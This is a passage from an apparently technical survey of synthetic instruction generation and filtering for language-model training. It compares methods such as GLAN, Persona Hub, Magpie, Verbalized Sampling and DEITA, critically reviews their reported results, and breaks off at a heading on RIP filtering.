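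Different labels can also lead to nearly the same request. "Household budgets, advice, retired teacher" and "grocery shopping, question, grandfather" could both produce "How can I spend less on food?" Sometimes an attribute has no effect, since a request to convert miles to kilometres is the same whoever makes it. If the persona makes no difference for half of the 200 pairs of topic and task, the grid contains at most 4,500 different requests (100 × 8 × 5 for one half and 100 × 5 for the other). Developers should therefore measure the diversity of the finished instructions as well as count labels.

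### Varying the wording and answer format

Attributes can also control how an instruction is phrased. *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, by NVIDIA researcher Nathawani, describes how the company does this with its Data Designer software. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the test results come from internal benchmarks.

According to Nathawani, an early version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model got 82% of multiple-choice questions right when the instruction was "Select the best answer" and 74% when it was "Which of the following is true?" Differences between wordings reached 15 points. He blames training data in which nearly every question has the same wording.

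The software keeps the question fixed and varies the text around it. It samples six attributes: sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area, and the order of the question and its instructions. These make 3,240 combinations. To each combination, the software adds one of 50 seed rows, which pair a general instruction with an answer format, such as putting the answer letter in double brackets.

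A model writes the new wording. Other prompts then check whether the instruction enforces the answer format, whether it matches the program that extracts the answer, and whether the whole text is coherent. About 15–20% of the results fail at least one of these checks. A fourth check grades the style. In the final training mixture, 25% of multiple-choice questions use one standard wording and the other 75% use varied wordings.

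Each format comes with an extraction rule, so a program can find the answer whether the model had to put it in a box or in brackets. The same instructions therefore work for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Nathawani's example generates 1,000 records, which he says cover "a broad slice" of the possibilities. If the software draws the six attributes independently, 1,000 records would cover about 860 of the 3,240 combinations, or 27%. Some combinations are contradictory, such as a "concise" tone with a "detailed" length, or a "strict" tone with "low" strictness. Together, these two contradictions account for 13% of all combinations. The style check covers tone and length, so it may catch the first contradiction, but its prompt doesn't include strictness.

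He says the 25/75 split worked best in internal testing but gives no scores for it. Even if the method works as described, it adds no new tasks and only makes a model less sensitive to wording.

### Taxonomies of subjects

For new tasks, developers need a good list of topics. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, took theirs from the structure of education. Their method, GLAN, has five steps:

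1. GPT-4 lists fields of human knowledge and skill, including vocational ones, and divides them into disciplines. People vote on which to keep, which leaves 126.
2. GPT-4 lists the subjects a student of each discipline should learn. The researchers repeat this ten times per discipline and get 100 to 200 subjects for each.
3. GPT-4 writes a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.
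4. A program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts, and GPT-4 writes a homework question that uses them.
5. GPT-3.5 answers the question.

Combining concepts makes the grid much larger. One session with five concepts has 31 possible selections, and two such sessions have 575 that include concepts from both. Li and colleagues generated 10 million questions with answers, or about 26 questions per class session using the middle values of the ranges above. They removed any questions that appeared in the benchmarks, but kept subjects that occur in several disciplines, such as calculus, because the repetition may reflect their importance.

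They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the result.

| Test | Mistral 7B | After GLAN |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 43.4 | 80.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.0 | 32.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.0 | 48.8 |
| MMLU, science and technical subjects | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 70.1 | 68.6 |

The questions covered every discipline, but the model improved only in technical subjects and got slightly worse in the rest of MMLU. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers helped with problems that need several steps, while humanities questions depend more on memory. If so, much of the gain came from the responses rather than the range of topics. The researchers compared GLAN with other finished models but not with a model trained on 10 million questions written without a taxonomy, so the effect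 of the taxonomy is unknown.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to preference data in Chinese. Its taxonomy is China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees, and it uses 724 of the 816 subjects, leaving out most of the foreign languages. For each subject, a model lists types of question in three rounds, then rewrites their descriptions to make them clearer and more realistic. It writes an instruction for each type and checks that nothing is missing, such as the article in a request for a summary. Instructions are also checked for tasks that a language model can't do, such as physical actions, and can be rewritten up to three times.

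GPT-4 produced 27,715 instructions this way, and DeepSeek-V2 produced 50,929. The two sets were distributed very similarly across the 12 main disciplines, which is good evidence that the taxonomy determined the mix more than the choice of model did.

To create preference pairs, Jin and colleagues collected responses from 65 models, grouped each instruction's responses into five clusters and kept one from each. The final preference dataset uses GPT-4's judgments of the pairs. To compare it with two open Chinese datasets, they made two supervised fine-tuned versions of each of five base models, then trained every version with both DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, TaP's data gave the best result in all 20 comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in 15 when DeepSeek-V3 was. GPT-4o may have favoured a familiar style, since GPT-4 had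 written the instructions and labelled the pairs.

The supervised results have a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues say that training on 19,840 TaP examples consistently beats training on BELLE, a set of 3.6 million. With GPT-4o as judge, Qwen2.5-7B scores much higher when trained on TaP, 6.45 against 4.88. But with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the two sets tie on Llama-3.1-8B, and BELLE beats TaP on Gemma-2-9B, by 4.37 to 4.24.

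TaP's preference data also has more instructions and much longer responses than the two open datasets, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the taxonomy. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for the improvement are not well understood.

### What a taxonomy leaves out

A taxonomy only covers what its creators thought of. One built from university degree subjects can miss everyday tasks such as declining a meeting, complaining to a landlord or planning a child's birthday party. TaP's catalogue also treats every degree subject similarly, so disciplines that are split into many degrees get more instructions, regardless of how often people ask about them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GLAN consists mostly of single questions with answers and lacks other useful types of data, such as long documents and conversations with several turns.

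This is a serious objection to using a subject list alone, but a weaker one to taxonomies in general. Seed instructions also have gaps, and those are harder to see. A developer reading a list of 724 subjects can notice that birthday parties are missing. With GLAN, the developer can add a discipline and generate questions for it without redoing the rest.

Developers can also test a taxonomy by sorting real user requests into its categories. If 45 of 300 requests fit nowhere, the taxonomy misses about 15% of that kind of traffic. If all 300 fit, it probably misses less than 1%, though this estimate applies only to users like those in the sample.

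### Listing ways to fail instead of subjects

A taxonomy can list types of difficulty instead of subjects. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this in the first stage of Self-Align, the method they introduced in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They defined 20 types of instruction that a model without outside information can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or ones that need legal expertise. The base model, LLaMA 65B, suggested topics for these types. The researchers removed duplicate topics, then had the model write an instruction for each type and topic. For example, the type "real-time information" and the topic "water" might lead to "How high is the Thames at Westminster right now?"

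Sun and colleagues added the topic-based instructions to others from ordinary Self-Instruct. The same model then wrote responses using 16 principles and five examples, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those responses. The whole process required fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. They report that the resulting assistant, Dromedary, beat Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on several benchmarks. The principles and later training stages also contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how much the topic method helped.

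The approach is still useful for preference training because a developer can use a list of failure types to add instructions that a set might otherwise lack, such as ones with false premises, which misled InstructGPT.

### Personas from web pages

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that, outside a narrow field, nobody can list every topic at every level of detail. They vary the imagined user instead of the topic. To build their collection, Persona Hub, they have a model read a web page and describe someone who is likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page about children's medicine might lead to a nurse at a children's hospital.

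Some people rarely appear in web text, so the model also generates personas for people with a close relationship to each existing persona. For example, it generates a young patient from the nurse and a beggar from a shelter worker. The researchers repeat this step six times, then remove personas whose wording or embeddings have a similarity above 0.9. After some simple quality filters, 1,015,863,523 personas remain.

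To write an instruction, a model is given one persona and asked to guess what that person would ask an AI system. The prompt can also include a few WildChat instructions, each with a persona inferred from it, which makes the results more like real users' requests. Tülu 3 also used instructions generated from personas.

Chan and colleagues tested the method on maths problems. GPT-4 wrote about 1.09 million problems, one for each persona, and GPT-4o solved them. Two experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found seven invalid. Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on 1.07 million of the problems, scored 64.9% on MATH, compared with 49.6% for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. This shows that the problems are useful for training, but whether the personas helped is unclear because there is no comparison with a million problems written without them.

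They also tested whether different personas lead to different problems. Problems generated from two personas were usually less similar than the personas themselves. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, the similarity between their problems was mostly 0.6 to 0.75. But the problems became more alike when the prompt required a particular subject, such as finance and probability. Combining personas with topics and formats will probably have the same effect.

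Chan and colleagues conclude that personas can ensure diversity even with a billion examples. Their test doesn't support that, because it compares one problem with only one other, whereas in a set of a billion, any of the other problems could be a near-copy. Embeddings may also exaggerate the differences between problems, as they did for the persona-varied maths problems in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

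### The problem of stereotypes

When Chan and colleagues gave a model the persona of a linguist, it wrote a maths problem about computational linguistics. This helps to vary maths problems. In a set of general instructions, however, it means that the nurse personas ask about nursing and the fisherman personas ask about fish, and neither ask for help with a tax form. The set then misses many ordinary requests and misrepresents who makes which requests.

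*DeepPersona* (2025) describes many current artificial personas as shallow and simplistic, and *Synthia* (2025) says that purely artificial ones suffer from inconsistent life stories and demographic bias. Adding more personas doesn't help if the model makes the same assumptions about each one.

Better data about people helps only partly. *Synthia* builds its personas from social media posts but cautions that the personas still reflect patterns in those posts. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) notes that large real-world datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people. A census, for example, might record someone's age and income but not what they would ask a chatbot.

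A simpler remedy is to use the persona less. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with existing requests, rewrite only half of them in the persona's style, and hide some of the persona's features at random. They do this because real users often make plain requests that reveal nothing about themselves. In attribute sampling, the developer can choose the topic independently of the persona, so the nurse sometimes asks about tax. This may produce a few odd combinations, but it stops the model from inferring every topic from the persona's job.

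A stereotyped persona, such as a predictable linguist, does little harm if developers only use it to get varied word problems. But if they want to estimate what nurses or elderly people need, they should collect instructions from those people instead of using personas.

### Writing the instruction for an existing document

Instruction backtranslation starts with human-written text and has a model generate an instruction that the text would answer. A web page about melting candle wax out of a tablecloth might become the answer to "How do I get wax out of a tablecloth?" The name comes from machine translation, where developers create training data by translating target-language sentences back into the source language.

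In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA to predict an instruction from its response, using 3,200 highly rated English examples from OpenAssistant. They then used the model to generate instructions for 502,000 sections of web pages.

A second model, trained on the same examples to produce responses from instructions, rated each new pair out of 5. The researchers trained an improved model on the best pairs and used it to rate every pair again. In this second round, 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total, scored at least 4.5. The researchers fine-tuned the final model, Humpback, on these pairs and the original examples.

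On AlpacaEval, Humpback 65B beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, compared with 71.8% for Guanaco 65B, which used 9,000 OpenAssistant examples and no web data. Without filtering, adding more web pairs didn't improve the model. Even the filtered pairs were no better than the OpenAssistant examples, but combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Li and colleagues think the web pairs added diversity while the OpenAssistant examples showed the model how an assistant should respond.

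The direct evidence for greater diversity is a chart of the main verbs and objects in the instructions. It shows more rare tasks in the web pairs, but the parser could analyse only 13% of those instructions and 8% of the original ones. The web pairs also brought in new responses, so the improvement in AlpacaEval doesn't establish that their instructions are more diverse.

Documents partly solve the problem of unforeseen topics, because they can supply topics, such as candle wax, that nobody thought of in advance. Developers who plan to replace the responses for preference training would do better to filter on the instruction alone. Li and colleagues rate the instruction and response together, which can reject a good instruction because the web page is badly written.

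But coverage then depends on what people publish. Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats, such as ASCII art, and the researchers suggest using more documents or giving rare kinds more weight. Private writing is harder to cover because few people post things like an email declining a budget meeting. The document also always serves as the response, so the method isn't well suited to requests that supply a text to work on, such as "Make this email shorter".

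## Why models repeat themselves when writing instructions, and what counters it

A developer who repeats the same prompt a thousand times, asking a trained assistant for "a request an office worker might send", will get many near-copies, even with random sampling. Each request is the assistant's response to that prompt, so if its responses vary little, the instruction set will too. Adding a different topic or document to each prompt helps prevent this by making the prompts differ.

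### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the repetition to the people who judge responses. They argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it's no better, and model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\epsilon(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the response's real quality, and its probability under the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stands in for how typical it is. $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the instruction. Putting this reward into the exact solution that DPO starts from gives

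$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

Suppose the base model chooses among three equally good requests: an email with probability 50%, a spreadsheet question with 30% and a travel plan with 20%. If $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, then $\gamma=3$. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The email's lead over the spreadsheet question grows from 20 percentage points to 61, even though the two requests are equally good.

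To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a preference dataset. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so some of this effect may be a preference for better writing.

The bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the diversity is lost before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poem continuations by Tülu 3 70B at each stage of training. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

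### Losses at each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7B versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, through each stage of post-training. It sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

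| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, while Instruct's training data came from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines where the loss occurs. That's plausible, but Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, so the two models aren't independent.

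Some of the lost diversity was variety among wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the loss remained on one coding benchmark and 83% on IFEval. RL-Zero kept its diversity, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while stories from the other two did so more than 97% of the time.

Wording can become more varied while the range of meanings narrows. On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A ROUGE-L filter could therefore pass a large batch of requests for roughly the same thing.

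### The chat format

Chat models receive text in a template that marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five trained models the same tasks both in the full template and as plain text. Plain text produced more diverse responses in 41 of 45 comparisons.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct recommended books, the entropy of the titles rose from 1.49 with the template to 4.03 without it. (These are presumably unnormalised entropies, since the paper's formula should give at most 1. If they use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 4 and 56 equally common books.) Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced diversity. Telling a model to be creative raised the entropy of travel recommendations from 2.10 to 3.51 but lowered that of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

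Dropping the template can make a model perform worse. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B model with the template and then removed it, the model's score fell from 39% to 24% on school maths and from 31% to 16% on IFEval. A reward model also preferred the best of its templated responses.

### Similarity between models

Using a second model won't help much if both tend to produce the same responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that responses are strikingly similar both within and between models. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters.

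Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found no such two-cluster pattern, whether they used clustering algorithms or labelled what each response compared time to. They also object to the baseline, the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

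All this evidence concerns responses such as stories, summaries and metaphors. It should apply most directly when a developer samples repeatedly from one fixed prompt, as in the office-worker example. Self-Instruct and attribute sampling change the prompt each time, so they probably lose less diversity.

### Magpie

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, use the chat template to generate instructions without seeds or a written prompt. The method has two steps:

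1. The developer gives a trained model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a plausible request, such as "What can I cook for six people if one is vegan?", and stops at the end of the turn.
2. A program puts the request into the normal template, and the model answers it.

It's not obvious why this works, since developers usually don't train models to predict the user's turn. Xu and colleagues found that it works even for models without that training, and suspect that these models still memorise something about the instructions. The lack of training on the user's turn could also explain why the template doesn't narrow the requests as much as one might expect. Preference training rewards typical responses, and a model writing in the user's turn may escape some of that pressure, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

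Magpie generated 3 million examples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Magpie-Air) in 206 GPU hours and 1 million with the 70B model (Magpie-Pro) in 614. Nearly all of that time went to generating responses. On a four-GPU server, the 3 million instructions took 1.55 hours and their responses took 50. A developer who plans to collect new responses for preference training can skip generating these.

Xu and colleagues provide eight measures for filtering. Five describe the instruction's length, task category, quality, difficulty and distance to its nearest neighbour. The other three describe the response's length, its reward score and how far that score exceeds a base model's. Their main filter for Magpie-Pro requires at least average quality, a neighbour distance above zero and a minimum reward, then keeps the 300,000 examples with the longest responses. This last rule suits an instruction set poorly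 because it removes requests that need only a short answer, such as the email declining a meeting.

#### How diverse the instructions are

In a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, 10,000 Magpie-Pro instructions covered the areas occupied by samples from Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, another model-generated set. This is weak evidence of diversity, for the same reason that *WizardLM*'s plot is. The mix is also uneven, because more than half the instructions are requests for information.

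Xu and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct, then trained the same base model separately on the Magpie and Self-Instruct sets. The Magpie-trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.2% for the Self-Instruct-trained model. They attribute the Self-Instruct set's lack of diversity to patterns in its seeds. But the two methods also prompt for responses differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of instruction diversity alone.

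Magpie produces few of the requests that a model predicts users are unlikely to make. The filtered Magpie-Pro set contains little maths, and a model trained on it scored 47.9% on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues generated 150,000 more maths, code and reasoning instructions by adding a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that described the model as a specialist chatbot. Including these raised the score to 63.1%. A safety tool flagged less than 1% of the original examples as potentially harmful. This suits supervised fine-tuning, but developers need another source of requests that a model should refuse.

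### Higher temperature

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a single token determines whether the office worker's request is an email, a spreadsheet question or a travel plan. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the email's probability from 78% to 66% and increases the travel plan's from 5% to 10.5%.

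But the temperature affects every other token too. Suppose a request has 30 tokens and, at a temperature of 1, the model has a 1% chance at each token of choosing a word that spoils the sentence. About 74% of requests come out intact. At 1.5, the chance of a bad word rises to about 4.5%, and only 25% come out intact.

Xu and colleagues generated instructions at temperatures of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 with three settings of top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens. Higher values of both clearly increased the average distance between each instruction and its nearest neighbour, and slightly lowered the quality ratings. Magpie-Air therefore combines batches made at temperatures from 1 to 1.25. In Yun and colleagues' tests on responses, a higher temperature increased diversity much less with the chat template than without it.

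### Base models and multiple generators

Base models produce more varied text than trained models, so a developer can have a base model write rough drafts and a trained model refine them, as in Zhu and colleagues' BARE. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, object that BARE needs both models in memory and can't be more diverse than its base model. The memory problem is minor for building an instruction set, because a developer can finish all the drafts before loading the second model. The limit on diversity is also fairly high, since Tülu's base model was about four times as diverse as its DPO version on poems.

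Quality is a bigger concern. Self-Instruct used an untuned GPT-3, and 8% of the instructions it generated didn't describe a valid task. The refining model can repair such drafts, but if it rewrites them freely, it may turn them into the kinds of requests it usually writes. A developer should instruct it to fix only faults, and measure the set's diversity before and after this step.

Using several generators helps to the extent that they tend to write different instructions. Xu and colleagues' results include a small test of this. Training on 1 million unfiltered Magpie-Pro examples gave a length-corrected win rate of 24.2%, and adding the 3 million from Magpie-Air raised it only to 24.5%. The Arena-Hard score fell from 16.7% to 15.5%. Both generators were Llama 3 models, so less closely related ones might do better. Adding a weaker generator also lowers the average quality. *No Single Best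 Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes a learned router to choose among models.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model for five requests, each with its probability, instead of one. A model that favors typical answers will give the most typical request when asked for one, but even a typical list of requests with their probabilities has to cover a range. The prompt can also ask only for requests with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and lowering this threshold increases diversity.

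On creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. On poems, Tülu 3 after DPO kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with the method, compared with about a quarter with ordinary prompting.

In the most relevant test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 maths questions per prompting method, and Qwen3-32B solved them. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on each set. The scores below are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks.

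| Prompt for the question writer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8 |
| One question at a time | 30.6 |
| Five questions at once | 34.3 |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation, and so on | 37.5 |

Asking for five questions at once accounts for 3.7 points of the improvement over asking for one at a time, and adding probabilities accounts for another 1.8. As with CoT-Self-Instruct, accuracy is only indirect evidence of diversity.

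*No Single Best Model for Diversity* casts doubt on the value of the probabilities. It measures how many of the valid answers models find to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to a request for a full list raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. It therefore makes sense to try asking for a list first, and a developer can then test whether adding probabilities helps.

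Both kinds of list can reduce quality. Zhang and colleagues found that quality dropped on creative writing, though less for larger models, and they warn that it falls if the list is too long. But in larger models, quality improved when the model reasoned first or spread the list over several turns.

### Intent Factored Generation

Ahmed and colleagues split sampling into two stages. The model first generates an intent, which is a few keywords or a short summary of the text to come, at a high temperature. It then generates the full text from that intent at a lower temperature. The extra randomness goes into the intent because changing one word there can change the whole meaning.

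The invented samples in the next table show how this might work for the prompt "Write a request an office worker might send to an assistant".

| Sampled plainly | Sampled intent | Request written from the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email declining a meeting. | decline, budget meeting | Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting. |
| Write a polite email to reschedule a meeting. | spreadsheet, missing row | Why does my spreadsheet total leave out the last row? |
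| Draft an email turning down a meeting invitation. | train strike, client visit | How can I get three clients from Leeds to York during a train strike? |
| Write a follow-up email after a team meeting. | leaving gift, small budget | Suggest a leaving gift under £30 for a colleague who gardens. |

The earlier figures show why two temperatures help. Suppose the intent is three tokens long and the model samples it at 1.5, then writes the 30-token request at 0.7. The travel plan still has a 10.5% chance, so the probability that 20 samples include none falls from 36% to 11%. If the risk of a bad word at a temperature of 1 is again 1%, about 84% of requests come out intact, compared with 25% when the temperature is 1.5 throughout.

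Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on responses, not on instruction writing. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B attempted 182 recent programming problems, writing its intents as comments in the code. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 55, compared with 48 under ordinary sampling. With one attempt, it solved 30, compared with 34 under ordinary sampling, because the method adds randomness. Using the same temperature for both stages still beat ordinary sampling over five or ten attempts, but by a smaller margin than using a different temperature for each stage.

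They also trained a chat model with DPO on responses annotated with intents. At any given level of diversity, a reward model scored the chat model's responses higher than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. The chat model matched or beat the ordinary model on nine of 15 undesirable traits, such as toxicity and incoherence, and did worse on the other six.

For instruction writing, the method resembles attribute sampling, except that the model chooses the attributes itself. The intents can therefore repeat too. But they're short and take little compute to generate, so a developer can sample thousands, discard the near-copies and generate full requests only from the rest.

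## Removing duplicates and filtering or repairing weak instructions

Whether people or models wrote it, a raw instruction set contains copies, test questions and requests that nobody could answer. Developers can deal with the cheapest problems first:

1. Remove exact copies, then near-copies.
2. Remove instructions that overlap with test sets.
3. Check that the remaining requests can be answered.
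4. Select for breadth and usefulness.

The last step can take a lot of compute because many methods judge an instruction by the responses it gets. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started with over 250,000 WildChat instructions, about 70,000 of which opened with the same template for writing Midjourney image prompts. The method normally generates 64 responses per instruction, so keeping those 70,000 would have required almost 4.5 million extra responses.

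### Copies and test questions

A program can find exact copies by comparing instructions while ignoring capitalization, spacing and punctuation. Finding near-copies requires a similarity threshold. For model-generated instructions, Yu and colleagues use Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L limit of 0.7, which can wrongly flag a new task as a copy. For borderline pairs, a better test is whether one good response would serve both instructions. A language model can apply it to the pairs that a similarity measure flags.

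It's usually better to keep some of the instructions that share a template than to delete them all. Yu and colleagues removed every Midjourney instruction, although some users want image prompts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also excludes WildChat users with more than 100 conversations, because programs often generate those users' instructions. Capping the number of conversations per user would limit the programs' influence while keeping some of what the heaviest human users asked for.

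Developers should remove test questions from the set before using it as seeds, since a model may write variations on them. Removing them matters even if developers discard the original answers, because the policy would still train on the test questions. Yu and colleagues removed instructions that overlap with AlpacaEval 2 from the validation set they used to decide when to stop training. WildBench needs particular care in their case because, like their data, it draws on WildChat. Developers should check for test questions again after rewriting instructions.

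### Requests that can't be answered

For questions with one correct answer, developers can use the Answer-Consistency filter from CoT-Self-Instruct. Yu and colleagues found that it worked better than self-consistency filtering, which checks whether repeated answers agree but doesn't compare them with a separate target answer.

Open-ended requests need a different check. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate each instruction from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format. One example in the paper, "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?", doesn't identify the monkey or the needle, but a model confidently answered 2 cm in one response and 2.5 cm in another. A preference between these two responses would be useless for training a reward model.

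### Selecting for quality and variety with DEITA

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEITA, a method for choosing examples that are complex, well answered and different from each other. One scorer rates the complexity of the instruction, and another rates the quality of the response. To train the complexity scorer, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it harder each time, and then rank and score all six versions together. They scored the versions together because ChatGPT gave most instructions similar scores when it rated them one at a time. They trained the quality scorer the same way, using successively improved responses.

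The selection has four steps:

1. Sort the pool by $c \times q$, highest first.
2. Take the next example and find the most similar one already chosen.
3. Add the example if their embeddings have a similarity below 0.9, and skip it otherwise.
4. Stop when the set reaches its intended size.

(The paper calls this measure a distance, but keeping only examples at a small distance would fill the set with near-copies, so it presumably means similarity.)

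The following invented example selects three instructions from five.

| Instruction | $c$ | $q$ | $c \times q$ | Highest similarity to a chosen one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a client visit to three cities during a train strike | 5 | 5 | 25 | | Keep |
| Plan a client visit to three cities during an airport strike | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 0.94 | Skip |
| Find out why a spreadsheet total omits the last row | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.30 | Keep |
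| Write to a landlord, citing the repairs clause in a lease | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.35 | Keep |
| Write a short email declining Thursday's budget meeting | 2 | 5 | 10 | | Not reached |

The email is left out because it is simple, even though the set contains nothing like it. The similarity rule prevents near-copies but doesn't guarantee coverage. Developers can fix this by running the selection separately for each kind of request. If they plan to replace the responses, they can also sort by complexity alone or rate the quality of the instruction instead.

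Liu and colleagues used DEITA to select 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, then trained LLaMA 13B on them with supervised fine-tuning. The model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 when the examples were chosen at random. Selecting for complexity alone gave 6.27, so most of the gain didn't require the similarity rule. In a separate test of variety, the rule raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17 on this pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on a weaker one. But random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in their other tests, so the second gain could easily be noise.

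In the DEITA experiments, 3,000 selected examples worked about as well as the entire pool, and performance eventually fell as the selection grew. DEITA's strength on MT-Bench came largely from coding, maths and reasoning, which fits its selection of more complex instructions.

### Three treatments of weak instructions

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) describes aggressive filtering as the main way to maintain the quality of model-generated data, apart from using a strong generator. In preference training, a filter can use several responses to each instruction. The next table compares two such filters with Lee and colleagues' method, which uses response scores to decide what to rewrite.

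| | AIR | RIP | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction source | ShareGPT | WildChat | UltraFeedback |
| Model trained with DPO | Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Responses used to judge an instruction | 5 from different models | 64 from the model being trained | 2 from the model being trained |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM, a reward model | ArmoRM |
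| Rule | Keep if the scores vary little | Discard if the worst response is poor or short, or far below the best | Rewrite if the lower score is under 0.13 |

#### Keeping instructions with similar scores

AIR, by He and colleagues, scores responses from 0 to 9 and calculates the variance of the scores for each instruction. It counts a variance of up to 1.5 as low and anything above 3 as high. If five responses to the meeting email score 8, 7, 8, 7 and 8, the variance is 0.24, so the instruction stays. A hard maths problem with scores of 9, 9, 2, 8 and 3 has a high variance of 9.36.

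Training on low-variance instructions beat training on high-variance ones by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. He and colleagues think this is because similar scores make the model learn fine distinctions instead of obvious errors. Low-variance instructions also beat, by an average of 2.2 points, a set that two language models had rated as excellent for clarity, specificity and coherence. When the researchers added the variance rule to their other improvements, the average rose by 1.07 points to 45.68.

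The results mostly held with Qwen2.5-72B as the scorer. But low-variance instructions weren't the best on Eurus, a suite of coding, maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests. This may be because hard problems with definite answers naturally produce both high and low scores.

A bad instruction can also produce scores with low variance. If every model invents an answer about the monkey, the scores might be 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2, which also have a variance of 0.24. AIR's full recipe reduces the risk of keeping such instructions by favouring pairs in which the preferred response scores at least 8.

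#### Discarding instructions with RIP

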